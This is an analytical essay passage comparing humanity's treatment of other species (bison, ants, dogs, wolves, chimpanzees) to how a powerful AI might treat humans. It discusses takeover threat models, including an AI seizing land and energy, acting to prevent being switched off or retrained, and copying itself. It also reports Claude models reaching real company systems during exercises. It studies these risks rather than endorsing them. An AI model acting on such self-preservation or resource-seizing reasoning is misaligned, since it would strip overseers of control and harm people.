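Wild mammals have lost roughly 85 percent of their biomass over the past 100,000 years, yet mammals as a whole now weigh about nine times as much as land mammals did then. People produced this increase by clearing land, breeding more productive crops and using fossil fuels to make fertiliser. The estimate for the distant past is very rough, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, but no plausible correction would make wild mammals the majority of mammal biomass today.

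People also protect wild animals that are of little practical use to them. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s, Europe's beaver and bison populations have each grown to more than 160 times their earlier size, and its wolf population to more than 19 times. The researchers attribute these recoveries to greater tolerance and note that they have mostly happened in rich countries. This fits the earlier point that even weak concern can protect someone when protecting them requires little sacrifice.

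Bison, cattle and dogs are counterexamples to the idea that a powerful species always destroys weaker ones, but they are less reassuring as a forecast of how AI would treat humans. Concern came in time to save the bison but too late for 46 of the 57 largest plant-eaters. Cattle are numerous because people eat them, and their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. Dogs live more comfortably, but people decide where they live, whether they breed and often when they die. If AI kept humans as humans keep dogs, humanity would survive but would still have lost control of its future, the outcome predicted in the second species argument.

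### Do most species get along?

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez thinks that people who fear AI pay too much attention to the worst cases. Brennan-Marquez discusses Bostrom's fable about sparrows that plan to raise an owl as their servant, which seems unlikely to end well for the sparrows. Other comparisons are available, he replies, so the question is which outcome is more likely. He describes three common relationships between species that don't end in catastrophe:

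- **Mutualism**, in which both sides benefit. Bees pollinate crops, so farmers have a reason to keep them alive.
- **Conflict avoidance**, in which each side finds it cheaper to stay out of the other's way. Swimmers move away from jellyfish and don't try to exterminate them.
- **Indifference**, in which one side pays the other no attention. Most people never think about plankton.

On this view, greater capability doesn't obviously make extermination more likely. A technology that made it easy to kill every jellyfish might also make it easy to keep jellyfish away from swimmers. An AI's choice between the two would then depend on their relative difficulty as well as on its goals.

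This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a large gap in power settles the matter. But the argument relies on past relationships between species as a guide to the odds, which depend heavily on which species one counts. About 0.6 percent of assessed species have died out in recent centuries, compared with 81 percent of the plant-eating mammals that weighed at least a tonne. These large mammals fared worse because each was worth hunting and they bred slowly. Very few mammals under 10 kilograms died out on the continents in the same period.

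Unlike plankton, humans occupy much of the best land, use a great deal of energy and could switch an AI off. An AI that wanted land or energy, or wanted to stay on, would find them hard to ignore. A farmer can clear a forest while indifferent to the animals in it, so indifference protects only those who have nothing the stronger side could use.

### Why people don't trade with ants

A common reply to the suggestion that AI might trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing to offer and couldn't stop people from taking anything they did have. Grace (2023) thinks this explanation is wrong, because ants could clean the inside of pipes, mend small cracks, chase other insects off crops or look for smoke inside walls, and people can't force them to do this work.

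Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day. For $5 a day, the colony could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour. People don't make this deal because they can't explain it to the ants. Even a simple deal, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the kitchen at once, would be better for both sides than poison.

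The main obstacle to trade between people and ants is that they can't communicate, but AI systems can already talk to people. Grace concedes that the comparison is worse for humans in another way, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. AI could become very powerful before that, however, so she thinks humans might remain useful in some niches for a while. She adds that even creatures with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way in exchange for something.

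Her explanation of why people and ants don't trade is convincing, but the ability to trade protects people only while an AI gains more from trading than from the alternatives. For example, a field might either feed a clerk who checks 100 invoices a day or, covered in solar panels, power machines that check 10,000. An AI that cared only about invoices could easily explain the job to the clerk, but it would get more invoices checked by taking the field. The ant comparison doesn't show this risk, because people can't seize an ant's skill at cleaning pipes the way an AI could seize land.

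The way humans have treated each other is also a warning. European settlers in North America could talk to the people who already lived there and traded with them for furs and food, but still took most of the land. How the settlers treated their neighbours often depended on whether they needed them, and they needed them less as the settler population grew.

### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

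The comparisons so far have involved gorillas, mice, bison, bees, ants and dogs, and they point to different conclusions. Critics object that people who warn about AI choose whichever animal produces the feeling they want. A popular example is the baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off its keeper's face when grown. Golden retriever puppies, however, usually grow up without hurting anyone. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a carefully raised creature could become dangerous, but not that this is likely. The critics would prefer detailed arguments about AI itself.

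Defenders of analogies reply that nobody can yet examine the AI systems in question, and that anyone who instead expects present trends to continue is also assuming that the future will resemble some part of the past. An explicit comparison at least lets other people see that assumption and dispute it, but only if whoever makes the comparison explains which similarity matters.

Carlsmith often uses the second species argument when he has to explain the risk in two sentences, but he worries that it presents a new kind of mind only as a competitor. In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he contrasts two documentaries. In one, a diver patiently befriends an octopus. In the other, an activist who loves grizzly bears lives among them for thirteen summers, until one eats him. Carlsmith thinks both men were right to look for a fellow creature, but the activist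 was wrong to assume the bears saw him as one. AI would be more confusing than a bear, because it could understand people extremely well and might have reasons to seem more like them than it is.

Breeding explains much of the difference between chimpanzees and golden retrievers, since people bred only the retrievers to be gentle. Whether AI developers can shape motives as dog breeders did is therefore a more useful question than which animal AI resembles. The table applies the same approach to six features of the relationship between humans and other animals.

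| Feature | Humans and other animals | AI and humans | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in power | Very large | Could become very large, but isn't yet | Holds only if AI gets far ahead |
| Competition for resources | People wanted land, meat and hides | AI could want land, energy and metals | Holds in part |
| Who shaped the stronger side's motives | Natural selection, with no say for the animals | Developers, through training | Weakens it if training works |
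| Shared language and culture | Almost none | AI learns from human writing | Weakens it somewhat |
| Ability to trade | Very limited | Good | Weakens it while people have something to offer |
| Number of rival agents | Many groups of people | Perhaps many AI systems, perhaps one | Could go either way |

The largest difference is in the third row, as Carlsmith says. But the golden retriever is an imperfect precedent for it, because breeders have always been more capable than their dogs. If a puppy bites, its owner can restrain it, and the breeder can choose different parents next time. Nobody has seen one species deliberately shape the motives of another that later became the more capable of the two.

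Language and culture are also a mixed advantage. A language model has far more information about human values than any hunter had about a mammoth's needs, and it may share some of those values. However, that information could also help it harm people, as knowledge of animals helps a hunter track them.

Rivalry among people has often made things worse for animals. A hunter who spares a pregnant bison gains nothing if the next hunter shoots it, so even hunters who want the herd to survive may keep killing. Competing AI systems could use up farmland or rivers for the same reason, even if each would prefer to leave people enough to live on. But people might also find allies among rival AIs, as wolves have among the lawyers who go to court to protect them. A single dominant AI could be generous without losing out to rivals, but nobody could restrain it if it wasn't.

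### Name the mechanism, then look for it in AI

A comparison with another species is worth taking seriously only when someone can identify the mechanism behind the result and show that AI has it or could develop it. Several of the mechanisms behind the fate of other species partly pass this test, but hunting mostly fails it. People killed mammoths for food. An AI would have no use for meat, and it could get carbon and iron much more easily from sources other than human bodies.

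The comparison with habitat loss applies to AI under certain conditions. Farmers cleared forests because they wanted more land, gave little weight to the animals there and were strong enough to take it. An AI with an open-ended goal could treat people the same way if it became powerful enough and cared little about them. The history of farming shows how much harm follows when all these conditions hold, but not how likely they are to hold for AI.

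The comparison with introduced species also holds, and it doesn't require AI to be more intelligent than people. Rats did great damage because someone released them into surroundings that had no defences against them. The Claude models that broke into real companies during practice exercises did little damage, but it came about in a similar way, because a mistake about which systems were connected let the models into surroundings their developers hadn't meant them to reach. An AI that could copy itself would be a closer parallel to an introduced species.

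Farmers killed wolves because wolves threatened their sheep, and an AI could have a similar reason to act against people. This reason applies more to humans than to most animals, such as gorillas, which can't stop the economic activity that is destroying their forest. People can switch off a computer, and almost any goal gives an agent some reason to prevent that.

The mechanisms that protected animals might not protect people from AI. Usefulness protects people at present, since AI systems depend on them for chips, electricity and repairs. That protection would end if machines could do all this work more cheaply. Farmers kept far fewer horses after they bought tractors, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

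People can stay fond of a dog after it stops being useful, partly because they have emotions that evolved for looking after children. An AI has no such history. Europeans let the wolf return because enough of them wanted wolves to exist, and an AI would have to acquire a similar wish for people to exist from its training. Unlike the wolves, which had no influence over what Europeans wanted, people have some influence over what an AI will want, at least until it can resist being retrained.
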